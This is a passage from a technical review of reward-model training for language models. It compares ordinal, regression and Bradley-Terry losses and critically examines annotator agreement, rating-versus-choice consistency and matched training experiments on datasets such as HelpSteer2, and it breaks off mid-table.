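Training with learned thresholds treats each rating as four yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is above 3, and adds up their log losses. If annotators rarely give a 5, the threshold between 4 and 5 moves up. With thresholds at −3, −2, −1 and 2, rewards of −1.5, 0.5 and 2.5 correspond to expected ratings of 2.85, 3.89 and 4.58. The rewards are equally spaced, but the second increase raises the expected rating less because the threshold for a 5 is far above the others.

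The thresholds change the spacing of the rewards more than their order. The gradient of this loss with respect to the reward works out as

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r}=\hat s-s,$$

where $\hat s$ is the model's expected rating. For a response with many ratings, the best reward therefore makes the expected rating equal the mean rating, so an ideal model ranks responses exactly as squared-error regression would. D still beats C. To recover the order of average opinions, the network would also have to predict the spread of opinions for each response, as $\sigma((r-t_k)/g)$ with a second output $g$. Whether a developer should want C to win is another matter, since C divides its readers.

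*WildReward* uses this kind of loss with four labels, which a language model assigned by reading the user's next message: explicit rejection, error correction, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. Peng and colleagues chose ordinal regression because it doesn't assume equal steps between these. But they compute the final reward as

$$R = 1+P(s>1)+P(s>2)+P(s>3),$$

which is the expected label. Equal steps thus return when the model produces its score, because moving from rejection to correction adds one point, and so does moving from engagement to satisfaction.

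The results are promising for absolute scores. On 948 held-out conversations, *WildReward* was significantly better than Bradley-Terry models at scoring well-received responses above badly received ones across different prompts. The test conversations came from WildChat and were labelled in much the same way as the training data, which favours *WildReward*, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the loss. Among datasets of equal size, those with ten times as many users consistently gave a better reward model. This would be expected if differences in individual severity average out, but more users probably also means more varied conversations.

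*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* starts from choices instead of ratings. Its reward is the average of the digits 1 to 9, weighted by the probability that the language model gives each one as its next word, so the model has no extra output layer. Taking the most probable digit instead lowered accuracy by 8.7 to 17.5 points, mainly because it produced many ties. With the same 32-billion-parameter starting model, the ordinal loss beat a standard Bradley-Terry loss by 1.1 to 2.1 points across benchmarks. Labels of bad, normal and good anchor the scale. The researchers assigned these labels to equal ranges of digits (1–3, 4–6 and 7–9) rather than having the model learn the ranges from the data.

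Neither ordinal reward model includes rater effects, and *PEBS* works on severity and stretch without learning thresholds. Combining the two corrections is mathematically simple:

$$P(s_{ij}>k)=\sigma\left(r_\theta(x_i,y_i)-\rho_j-t_k\right),$$

where $\rho_j$ is the severity of rater $j$. The harder requirement is the data. A developer needs the individual ratings, an identifier for each rater and enough overlap between raters, and a dataset that contains only averages provides none of these.

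## Studies of how annotators rate and choose

Correcting for individual raters requires data that record who gave each score. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) collected such data for translations. Earlier, training a translation system on 148,000 five-star ratings from users of an online shop had given disappointing results, possibly because the ratings were unreliable. The 2018 study examined how reliably people rate translations and whether comparing translations works better than rating them.

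### Rating and comparing translations

The team translated German sentences from TED talks with two systems, one general and one adapted to the talks. They selected 400 pairs of translations that were similar in length but differed in how closely they matched a reference translation. Sixteen students rated the 800 translations one at a time on a five-point scale. Fourteen students compared the 400 pairs and could answer that they had no preference. A quarter of the material appeared twice, in different parts of the task, so that the team could measure how consistently each student answered.

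They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Full agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

| | Agreement between raters | Agreement with oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 0.231 | 0.401 |
| Ratings, standardised for each rater | 0.282 | 0.401 |
| Pairwise choices | 0.239 | 0.509 |

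Agreement between raters was similarly low in both formats. Standardising each person's ratings only reduced disagreement from 77 to 72 per cent of the chance level, so differences in severity and in the use of the scale explain a small part of it. Standardising doesn't change raters' agreement with themselves, because it applies one formula to all of a person's scores. The reduction in disagreement was statistically significant, but the test overstates the certainty because it treated every pair of raters as a separate observation, even though each rater belongs to many pairs.

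People agreed with themselves more when they chose than when they rated (0.51 against 0.40), but the difference was not significant (p = 0.16). The reported test implies an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval of −0.05 to 0.26 for the difference, so the study is compatible with either no advantage for choices or a large one.

#### Removing raters and removing items

The team then removed raters whose agreement with themselves fell below a threshold. For standardised ratings, a threshold of 0.49 kept eight of the 16 raters and increased agreement between raters from 0.28 to 0.51. For choices, a threshold of 0.66 kept five of the 14 and increased agreement from 0.24 to 0.39. Agreement increased more for ratings because more participants in that task had been inconsistent with themselves.

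Selecting people for agreeing with themselves doesn't automatically make them agree more with each other, so the gain in agreement is good evidence that careless or confused raters caused much of the disagreement. It is weak evidence that ratings are better than choices, because the two thresholds differ and only a handful of people remained in each group.

Removing the items with the most varied answers produced the opposite pattern. With at least 70 per cent of the items left, agreement was 0.32 for ratings and 0.35 for choices. Part of the rise is automatic, but the larger gain for choices suggests that disagreements over choices are concentrated in hard pairs. Consistent with this, participants who compared translations reported trouble when the two were similar or similarly bad. Those who rated translations found it hard to weigh different kinds of error against each other, and to score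 a long sentence with few but serious mistakes. On average, participants scored comparing 5.7 and rating 4.8 on a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy).

Developers who collect ratings may gain most from repeating some items to find inconsistent raters, while those who collect pairwise choices may gain more from identifying pairs in which neither response is clearly better.

### Rating first and choosing afterwards

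The HelpSteer2 annotators rated two responses, then recorded their preference between them on a scale from −3 to 3 and wrote a justification. Wang and colleagues left zero off the scale to stop annotators from staying neutral. Annotators could avoid choosing only by marking both responses as invalid.

The choices followed the ratings closely. The gap between two responses' helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the strength of the preference. The ratings differed by 3 or 4 points in 93 per cent of strong preferences, and most often by one point in slight ones. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared ratings with choices in 6,667 training pairs. The chosen response had the higher rating in 5,494 pairs, an equal rating in 1,052 and a lower one in 121, or about 2 per cent of the pairs with unequal ratings.

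However, the choices aren't an independent check on the ratings, because annotators made them just after rating the responses. Both formats also slightly favour the second response. Annotators preferred the second response in 41.6 per cent of tasks and the first in 36.5 per cent, and they rated the second higher in 39.3 per cent and the first higher in 33.9 per cent. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or annotators may favour what they read last. If reading order is the cause, both formats contain the same error, and comparing them cannot reveal it.

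#### Preferences between equally rated responses

Annotators consistently preferred one response over the other in 45.5 per cent of pairs with equal helpfulness scores. Wang and colleagues take this as support for the idea that people distinguish responses more finely when choosing between them than when rating them. The idea is plausible, but two features of the data inflate the figure.

Rounding is one cause of these ties. According to Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, the released HelpSteer2 score is a rounded mean, so some tied responses had slightly different average ratings before rounding.

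The other is chance. Suppose two responses are equally good and each annotator, forced to choose, tosses a coin to decide which one to slightly prefer. Three annotators will all pick the same response a quarter of the time. With five annotators, at least three must agree, so keeping the three closest answers, as NVIDIA did, always gives a consistent preference. HelpSteer2 averaged 3.41 annotators per response. If about a fifth of the pairs had five annotators and the rest had three, coin tosses alone would produce a consistent preference in about 40 per cent of pairs. The share with five annotators is probably lower among tied pairs that survived the filters, so the chance level lies between 25 and 40 per cent. Annotators may well have real preferences between equally rated responses, but probably in far fewer than 45.5 per cent of cases.

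### How filtering raises agreement

The same rule explains a rise in inter-rater agreement. The weighted kappa was 0.489 for the raw preferences. It rose to 0.843 when Wang and colleagues kept only the three closest answers to each task and dropped the tenth of tasks where even those differed by more than two points. They then dropped the 22 per cent of remaining pairs whose average preference rounded to zero, and kappa reached 0.878, which they consider a sign of good reliability.

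The final kappa is almost useless for measuring whether people agree on the better response, because the filters remove every case where they don't. The scale has no zero, so if three ratings include both positive and negative values and differ by no more than two points, each must be −1 or 1. Their average rounds to zero, and the pair is removed. The retained annotators therefore chose the same response in every remaining pair, and kappa is below 1 only because they still differ on how strong the preference is.

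Random answers would score even higher on this measure. If every annotator chose between −1 and 1 at random, the surviving pairs would have unanimous answers and a kappa of exactly 1.

The filtered data may still be good for training, because dropping disputed pairs leaves clearer examples and probably less noisy labels. But 0.489 is the better estimate of how often a new annotator would agree with an existing one on a new pair.

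Raw agreement also gives the fairest comparison between formats. Agreement on helpfulness ratings was 0.465 in the first batches, close to the 0.489 for preferences. In the translation study, it was 0.231 for ratings and 0.239 for preferences. In both projects, asking for choices instead of ratings barely improved agreement before filtering. Filtered figures are harder to compare. With roughly the same two filters, kappa was 0.791 for ratings and 0.843 for preferences, but a two-point spread covers half of the 0-to-4 rating scale and only a third of the −3-to-3 preference scale, so the spread rule is stricter for preferences.

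Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show how much the choice of annotators matters for ratings too. They estimate the reliability of a single HelpSteer2 rater at 0.48 using everyone's ratings, and at 0.78 using only the three that NVIDIA kept.

### Ratings and choices from different people

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings and pairwise preferences from different annotators. They used 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, and recruited 26 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Thirteen rated single responses from 1 to 7, and the other thirteen compared two responses at a time and could call them equal. Four people judged each item, and the researchers combined three of their answers.

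They then turned the ratings into choices and checked whether the two formats gave the same result, counting a tie as a separate result. The results matched for only 40.6 per cent of pairs. The table shows this figure beside the HelpSteer2 counts, which exclude pairs with a tied preference.

| Result | HelpSteer2 | Bansal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 82.4% | 27.3% |
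| Opposite winners | 1.8% | 14.2% |
| Equal ratings, but one response preferred | 15.8% | 27.5% |
| Different ratings, but no preference | excluded | 17.5% |
| Tie in both formats | excluded | 13.3% |

Most of the mismatches are mild, with a tie in one format. The two formats have different winners in 14.2 per cent of all pairs. Among pairs where both formats have a winner, the winners differ 34 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent in HelpSteer2.

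#### Is the format to blame?

Bansal and colleagues conclude that people judge quality differently when they rate responses than when they compare them. In one example, annotators who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated the responses marked the denser one down heavily for not following the instructions.

But different people gave the ratings and the choices, and people disagree even when they answer the same question. In the study, one worker's choices agreed with the majority choice of three others 62.7 per cent of the time, with half a point given when only one side called the pair equal. Under the same scoring rule, the ratings and choices in the table agree 63.1 per cent of the time (40.6 plus half of 45.0). Changing both the format and the people thus gives about the same agreement as changing only the people.

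The two percentages aren't perfectly comparable, because three people's combined answer is more stable than one person's. Two groups of three using the same format should therefore agree somewhat more than 62.7 per cent of the time. The format may account for that difference, but ordinary disagreement between people could explain most of the main result.

Another test supports this reading. The researchers also collected ratings from people who saw both responses side by side. When converted into choices, these ratings disagreed with the ratings of single responses for 58 per cent of pairs, almost exactly the rate at which ratings and choices disagreed. Both sets of ratings used a scale from 1 to 7, so the answer format can't explain the disagreement between them. Seeing the responses together may change what people notice, or the ratings may be noisy.

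The evidence that format affects judgements is stronger for language models. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave both the ratings and the choices for 42,000 pairs, so differences between annotators cannot explain the mismatches. Its ratings and choices disagreed for 58 per cent of pairs. When both formats produced a winner, the winners differed 38 per cent of the time. Changing the model's randomness setting had only a slight effect on the mismatch rate. In a smaller test, GPT-4 had a mismatch rate of 50 per cent, so the inconsistency may be partly due to GPT-3.5-Turbo being a weak judge.

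#### Why HelpSteer2 is so different

Several differences in design lower the HelpSteer2 figure. Its annotators chose right after rating the same two responses, so the ratings and the choice reflected one reading and one person's taste. Scale AI checked the work, and NVIDIA removed the pairs on which annotators disagreed most. The pairs were probably also easier to judge, because HelpSteer2's two responses always came from different sources, while Bansal and colleagues sampled all of theirs from one small model. They found that the contradictory pairs were closer in rating than the consistent ones.

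Neither study shows how often a trained annotator would contradict an earlier rating when asked for a choice some weeks later. A developer would need to know this rate, which probably lies between 2 and 34 per cent, before substituting one format for the other. Survey researchers have been comparing ratings with rankings for longer. According to Wang and colleagues, a 1985 study found that the two represent overall preferences about equally well but bring out different aspects of them, and a 2000 study found that forced rankings distinguish more clearly between items.

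### Ratings of different prompts

Selection across prompts depends on whether the ratings differ systematically from one prompt to another. The usual measure is the share of the variance that lies between prompts:

$$\rho=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

$\rho$ equals the correlation between the ratings of two responses to the same prompt. If $\rho$ is zero, a high rating for one response gives no reason to expect a high rating for the other.

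On the validation data, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated the share at 0.26 for HelpSteer and −0.01 for HelpSteer2. (A share can't be negative, but an estimate of a share near zero can be.) HelpSteer's ratings have a variance of about 0.96, so a share of 0.26 means that prompt averages typically differ from the overall mean by about half a point.

Measurement noise does not explain the difference between HelpSteer and HelpSteer2. Each HelpSteer response had a single rater, and the noise in single ratings hides part of the agreement between the ratings of responses to the same prompt. Correcting for this noise raises HelpSteer's share to between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on how reliable one assumes a single rater to be, while HelpSteer2's share stays close to zero.

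#### Side-by-side rating

The way annotators saw the responses may explain part of the difference. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) asked annotators to rate each response independently. For HelpSteer2, annotators rated two responses in sequence, and Wang and colleagues wanted them to give a much better response a much higher score.

That instruction could turn an absolute rating into a partly relative one. Suppose the two responses to a hard prompt deserve a 1 and a 2, and those to an easy prompt deserve a 3 and a 4. An annotator who uses the scale mainly to show which response is better may give a 2 and a 3 both times. The gap between the responses to each prompt is still correct, but the two-point difference between the prompts is lost.

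#### Response sources

HelpSteer's four responses to each prompt came from one 43-billion-parameter model. If that model was bad at a task, all four responses were likely to be bad, lowering the prompt's average. HelpSteer2 used models with 8 to 340 billion parameters, and human writers supplied 5.9 per cent of the responses. This mix matters because two unrelated sources are less likely to both fail on the same prompt.

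Mixing sources also increases the differences between responses to the same prompt, which by itself lowers the share of variance due to prompts, but not by enough to explain the whole drop. Differences between prompts contributed a variance of about 0.25 in HelpSteer. The same amount in HelpSteer2, where the total variance is 1.61, would be a share of about 0.15, but the upper limit of the estimate from HelpSteer2's large training set is only 0.04. The variance between prompts must therefore have shrunk too, perhaps because different models fail on different prompts.

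#### Raters and prompts

About 200 people annotated HelpSteer and about 1,000 annotated HelpSteer2. If the same HelpSteer annotator often rated several responses to one prompt, that person's strictness or leniency would look like a difference between prompts. Part of HelpSteer's 0.26 could therefore reflect how strict the annotators were rather than how good the responses were. NVIDIA averaged three raters for HelpSteer2, which weakens this effect.

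The prompts also changed between HelpSteer and HelpSteer2. HelpSteer's were mostly business tasks, many with a long reference text to summarise or search, and averaged 2,492 characters. HelpSteer2's came mainly from real ChatGPT conversations and averaged 713 characters. NVIDIA removed non-English prompts and those containing code because the annotators lacked the skills to judge them. This may have removed some prompts on which models did especially well or badly.

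All of these changed at once between the two datasets, so no analysis of the existing ratings can separate their effects. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski acknowledge this for the response sources, the raters and the rating procedure. A new experiment could isolate at least one cause by showing HelpSteer2's responses to similar annotators one at a time, in shuffled order. If the share then rose well above zero, side-by-side rating would be the likely explanation.

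### Drift within one person

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looks at people who rated identical responses more than once in PRISM, a dataset with scores from 1 to 100. One annotator gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, a difference of about 1.3 points on a five-point scale. The paper deliberately examines cases where scores changed, so the example shows how large such changes can be, not how common they are.

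*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) tested how consistently two annotators labelled sentences from research papers, including whether the wording was annoying, by hiding 80 repeated items among them. One annotator gave the same label again for 61 of the repeats and the other for 67. The share of recent sentences that the second annotator labelled annoying rose from 5.6 to 10.0 per cent between two batches done on different days, but stayed flat within each batch.

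These were category labels, not ratings, but the pattern matters for both. An annotator's standard may shift between sessions, and a chart of gradual change within a session would not show it. Because the items were shuffled, the shift did little harm to comparisons between sentence types.

### Culture and the use of the scale

People from different countries can also use the same scale differently. *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (2026) compared Chinese ratings of technology with ratings collected in another language. The two groups gave similar scores to scenarios where the technology showed empathy but different scores where it did not. This fits earlier research, where Chinese respondents avoided extreme low ratings more than British respondents did but used the high end equally. Other studies found that East Asian respondents use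 the middle of a scale more than North Americans do.

In the rating model from the previous section, avoiding only the low end is a smaller stretch combined with a positive shift. If a developer corrected only for the shift, by giving both groups the same mean, the first group's scores for good responses would be too low. The difference between the groups may also reflect opinion, since a cold machine might bother one group less. The results don't show whether it does, because the study recruited the two language groups through different channels.

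*Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) uses two simple checks that would also work for reward-model data. It compares groups on each person's mean rating and the proportion of that person's ratings that are 1 or 5, and it repeats the main analysis with each person's ratings standardised. As with any correction for raters, the groups need to have rated comparable items.

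### Annotation time

Comparisons are often quicker than ratings, but the time saved depends on the task. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the median time was 1.92 minutes for a comparison and 4.73 minutes for scoring with a rubric, a list of separate criteria. Much of that difference could come from the length of the rubric, so a single overall rating would probably be faster than rubric scoring. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant time advantage for comparisons. Rating a caption took about ten seconds, much of it spent reading.

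*Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found comparisons substantially faster than ratings in every condition, but its table of times covers only five people. It also reports half as many disengaged participants with comparisons as with ratings, but the counts were only one and two out of seven.

The cost of annotation depends on the number of judgements as well as the time each one takes. Wang and colleagues point out in *HelpSteer* that the number of ratings grows in proportion to the number of responses, while the number of possible pairs grows with its square. Four responses need four ratings or six comparisons. A developer can avoid much of the extra work by comparing only some of the pairs or by asking for a ranking, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. With two responses per prompt, as in HelpSteer2, one comparison replaces two ratings and is likely to be cheaper.

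## Experiments that train both ways on matched data

Cheaper labels aren't worth the savings if they produce a worse reward model. To compare the formats fairly, researchers must train one reward model on ratings and another on choices and keep everything else the same.

Wang and colleagues set three conditions for a fair test: the same prompts and responses, labels that annotators gave directly in each format, and labels good enough for a difference to show. On label quality, they cite earlier work in which a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF scored below 55 per cent on Chat-Hard, so close to guessing that the choice of loss hardly matters. A fourth condition is equal tuning, with the same number of attempts for each method and a winner chosen on data other than the final test.

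Even then, the match is incomplete, because rating two responses gives two numbers, while comparing them gives one choice, or none if the annotators are split. Researchers can equalise the responses, the annotation hours or the training steps, but rarely all three.

### Translation models in 2018

*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* trained both kinds of reward model on the 800 translations that students had rated or compared. For regression, the team standardised each person's ratings, averaged them and rescaled the result to between 0 and 1. For Bradley-Terry training, they used the share of people who preferred each translation, so the training target reflected any disagreement.

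The reward models were small networks of an older type, without the pretrained language model that developers start from today. To keep them from memorising 800 examples, the team added 90,000 translations from other domains, scored automatically against reference translations. Four in five training batches came from this extra data.

The test used 1,314 new translations. The team measured the correlation between the rewards and translation error, which counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference. A good reward model gives high rewards to translations with low error, so a more negative correlation is better.

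| Labels | Regression | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| All human labels | −0.219 | −0.131 |
| Human labels from the most consistent raters | −0.234 | −0.126 |
| Labels simulated from reference translations | −0.257 | −0.131 |

The paper attributes regression's lead to the reliability of the ratings, but the last row suggests another cause. In that row, a formula produced both kinds of label from the same automatic scores, so neither contained human error, yet regression led by even more. The simulated preference probabilities also kept all the information about the gaps between scores, because their log-odds equalled those gaps.

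The test may explain part of the lead. It ranked translations of many different sentences in one list, but Bradley-Terry training doesn't determine the offset in the scores for each sentence. A Bradley-Terry model could therefore order every pair of translations of the same sentence correctly and still correlate poorly over the whole list. The team also suspected that overfitting kept the correlations low, especially for the Bradley-Terry models.

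They then used the reward models to train a translation system with reinforcement learning and measured the result in BLEU, which scores overlap with reference translations from 0 to 100. The score rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with the regression model and to 27.8 with the Bradley-Terry model. Both final scores are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.09 respectively, so random variation between reinforcement learning runs is unlikely to explain the gap. The runs don't measure how much the result would change with a freshly trained reward model.

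Both gains were modest compared with computing the reward for every sampled translation directly from the reference. That system reached 32.5, and the two reward models achieved about a fifth and a seventh of its improvement. The Bradley-Terry model may also have been at a disadvantage because the team subtracted a running average of all rewards as the baseline, which leaves differences in offset between sentences as noise in the updates.

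### HelpSteer2-Preference at 70 billion parameters

Wang and colleagues started every reward model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. They trained the regression models for two passes through the HelpSteer2 ratings and the Bradley-Terry models for one pass through the preference choices, because a second pass led to overfitting. They chose from three learning rates for each recipe. The table shows each reward model's percentage accuracy on RewardBench.

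| Reward model | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, five attributes | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Regression, helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Margin Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
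| Plain, started from helpfulness regression | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Margin, started from helpfulness regression | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Scaled, started from helpfulness regression | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| The same scaled model, weights extrapolated | 94.1 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |

The best regression model scored 93.0, and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch scored 92.7. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the labels. Plain Bradley-Terry training, which does not use the strength of each preference, scored 1.5 points lower than helpfulness regression.

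The differences in individual categories were larger than the overall gap and went in both directions. Plain Bradley-Terry trailed regression by about 4 points on Chat-Hard and on Safety. It led by 2.1 on Reasoning, so a developer who wanted a reward model for mathematics or code would have had little reason to prefer regression.

The two methods used different amounts of data and computation. Preference training used the 6,766 pairs that remained after NVIDIA's filtering, while regression used ratings for about 10,100 prompts. Training a regression model took 24 node-hours (a node is a server with eight processors), and training a Bradley-Terry model took 8. The scaled loss therefore nearly matched regression with a third less data and a third of the computation. That favours preference training if computation is the main expense, but a developer who pays for annotation also pays for the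 discarded pairs.

#### Are the gaps larger than noise?

Wang and colleagues report no repeat runs, so the noise has to be estimated indirectly. Some of it comes from the test itself. If two reward models disagree on 5 per cent of RewardBench's 2,985 tasks, and all tasks count equally, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 0.4 points. The true figure is probably a little higher, because the overall score gives small categories as much weight as large ones.

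After submitting the paper, the team learned that 42 prompts in their data overlapped with RewardBench, mostly because of common opening phrases. They removed these prompts, less than half a per cent of the data, and retrained the model that had scored 93.7. The new version scored 93.3. If the overlap had little effect, as they believe, this difference of 0.4 gives a rough idea of how much the score can vary from retraining alone.

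The reported scores are somewhat optimistic because of how the team selected its models. For each run, the team tested up to four checkpoints on RewardBench and reported the best. With three learning rates, that allows up to twelve attempts per recipe. Both methods had this advantage, so it inflates the scores more than the differences between them. The extrapolated model had a further advantage because the team tried 28 extrapolation factors before choosing 1.52.

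The 0.3-point lead of regression over scaled Bradley-Terry and the 0.4-point gain from extrapolation are therefore too small to be meaningful. The 1.5-point deficit of plain Bradley-Terry is more likely to be real, though a single run isn't enough to confirm it. Starting from the regression model improved scores with all three Bradley-Terry losses, by 1.2, 1.5 and 1.0 points, and these gains are more convincing together than any one would be alone.

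#### New labels or a second stage?

The combined model's result could be due to learning from both ratings and choices, or to having two stages of training. Wang and colleagues ran two further experiments that help separate these explanations.

One experiment kept the two stages but replaced the annotators' own choices with pairs derived from the ratings. Training the scaled Bradley-Terry stage on these pairs gave a score of 92.9, no better than the 93.0 of the regression model it started from. With the annotators' choices, the second stage reached 93.7. So a second stage alone does not appear to help, and the choices add information that the ratings lack.

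In the other experiment, they kept both sets of labels and reversed the order. Regression after Bradley-Terry training scored 92.2, worse than regression alone. The large mismatch between the two reward scales may explain this. If so, shifting and rescaling the Bradley-Terry output before the regression stage could fix the problem, but they don't report trying it.

The new labels and the order therefore both seem to matter, but the evidence for the labels is a single difference of 0.8 points, about twice the estimated noise. Starting from the regression model raised the score to only 92.7 with the plain loss and 93.0 with the margin loss, and only the scaled loss surpassed the regression model.

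Filtering the annotations mattered as much as choosing the loss. When the team repeated the recipe that scored 93.7 but included the most disputed tenth of tasks, the score fell to 92.7. When they also averaged all the annotations for a task instead of the closest three, it fell to 92.3. Researchers who compare two losses but clean the two datasets differently could easily mistake the effect of the cleaning for the effect of the loss.

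#### Choices and converted ratings in policy training

The advantage of real choices over converted ratings was larger in direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy without a reward model. Wang and colleagues trained one policy on the choices and another on pairs made from the ratings, using the same hyperparameter search for both. They tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena Hard, two benchmarks in which GPT-4 judges a model's answers against those of a fixed baseline model.

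| Training data | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| Pairs made from ratings | 32.6 | 47.7 |
| Choices | 40.4 | 52.8 |

The gap of nearly 8 points on AlpacaEval is more than three standard errors. The policy trained on converted ratings did worse than the starting model on both benchmarks, while the one trained on choices did better on one and may have done worse on the other. The loss variant made no visible difference here, with the plain, margin and scaled versions all scoring between 40.4 and 41.1 on AlpacaEval.

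This result supports the condition that annotators should make the choices themselves, but it doesn't compare the two kinds of reward model. For reinforcement learning, the team used the 94.1 model and an older regression model, built on Llama 3, that scored 88.8 on RewardBench. The 94.1 model gave a better policy, as expected from its higher accuracy. The team did not train a policy with the 93.0 regression model, so the experiment doesn't show whether reward models with nearly equal accuracy would produce equally good policies.

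### Forty smaller models

With smaller models, regression did much better than pairwise training. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, used the same NVIDIA data to train reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters. Regression scored higher on RewardBench for 37 of them. Its average was about 76 per cent, compared with 63 for Bradley-Terry training.

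| Starting model | Regression | Bradley-Terry | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 59.0 | 61.6 | −2.6 |
| Gemma-2B | 64.6 | 61.8 | 2.8 |
| Phi-3-small (7.4B) | 72.4 | 74.1 | −1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.5 | 76.1 | 10.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.2 | 68.7 | 14.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 88.1 | 72.3 | 15.8 |
| Falcon3-10B | 85.9 | 57.7 | 28.2 |

Ahrabian and colleagues conclude that regression depends less on the quality of the starting model, and that the gap between the two methods is much smaller for strong models such as Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. That would fit the near-tie at 70 billion parameters, but their own scores don't support it well. The average gap is 5 points for models below 3 billion parameters, about 16 for those above 6 billion, and 20 for the five models with the best regression scores. The gap may be narrow for the smallest models because neither method lifts them far above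 guessing, but nothing in these results suggests that it would close with size.

#### Why did Bradley-Terry training do so badly?

Missing ties can explain only a small part of the difference. The choice data leave out pairs that annotators found hard to separate, so the Bradley-Terry models saw about a third fewer prompts. But NVIDIA left out the same pairs and still got nearly equal scores with the two methods. For the missing ties to explain more of the difference, losing those prompts would have to hurt small models far more than large ones.

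Binary labels are another possible cause. Ahrabian and colleagues trained their preference models with the plain loss, which ignores the strength of each preference, while their regression models learned from ratings of five attributes. At 70 billion parameters, ignoring preference strength lowered the score by a little over a point, and a regression model trained on helpfulness alone did as well as one trained on all five attributes. Smaller models may need the extra labels more. Ahrabian and colleagues could have tested this by training regression models on helpfulness alone.

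The Chat scores suggest that Bradley-Terry training failed for two large Falcon3 models. Chat has the easiest pairs, and even the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model got 90 per cent of them right after regression. After Bradley-Terry training, Falcon3-10B got 53 per cent right and Falcon3-7B got 51. Slightly poorer labels alone would not explain scores this close to chance. Ahrabian and colleagues also report much more overfitting and instability with Bradley-Terry training.

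Each method was tuned over ten learning rates, from 0.5 to 5 millionths for Bradley-Terry and from 0.1 to 9 millionths for regression, but Bradley-Terry got far fewer updates. With 64 pairs per step, one pass through the choices gives only about 106 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 20. Two passes through the ratings give about 630. NVIDIA's Bradley-Terry models needed even fewer updates, about 53, but they started from a much larger model, which may need less training.

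Choosing among the Bradley-Terry checkpoints was also difficult. Ahrabian and colleagues picked the one with the best validation accuracy, but HelpSteer2-Preference has only 352 validation pairs. An accuracy of 65 per cent on that many pairs has a standard error of about 2.5 points. With five or so checkpoints for each of ten learning rates, the chosen checkpoint could easily have come first by luck. This could have lowered the result by a few points, though hardly by 20.

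The study is good evidence that regression is easier to train well on this dataset with a standard recipe, which matters to a developer with limited time. It is weak evidence that ratings contain more useful information than choices. Training the Bradley-Terry models with more steps, several random seeds and a larger validation set would show how much of the gap remains.

### Training with both losses at once

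Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry head and a set of rating heads together by adding their losses, instead of training in two stages. The pairs and the ratings can come from different prompts. A developer can use the Bradley-Terry head, the average of the rating heads, or the average of both.

Both kinds of head improved in all four main settings, which combined two starting models with two pairs of datasets. The larger pair of datasets had 400,000 preference pairs and the GPT-4 ratings in UltraFeedback, and the smaller had 40,000 preference pairs and the human ratings in HelpSteer2. The table shows RewardBench scores.

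| Starting model and setting | Rating heads alone | Rating heads, joint | Bradley-Terry alone | Bradley-Terry head, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, larger | 50.6 | 63.6 | 68.2 | 72.8 |
| Gemma-2B, smaller | 55.8 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 71.0 |
| Mistral-7B, larger | 76.3 | 80.7 | 76.3 | 79.8 |
| Mistral-7B, smaller | 66.0 | 79.9 | 68.5 | 77.8 |

The gains for the Bradley-Terry head may not be specific to training on ratings. Zhang and colleagues took the baseline scores from an earlier paper, which also tested a method that trains the reward model to keep generating text while it learns from pairs. The best version of that method scored 71.5, 69.5, 79.5 and 76.4 in the four settings, achieving most of the improvement without using ratings. Almost any second task may keep the network from overfitting to the pairs.

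#### Weak baselines

The size of the gain for the rating heads depends heavily on the baseline. Ahrabian and colleagues trained the same starting models on HelpSteer2 ratings and got much better results.

| Starting model | Zhang and colleagues, ratings only | Zhang and colleagues, joint | Ahrabian and colleagues, ratings only |
|---|---|---|---|
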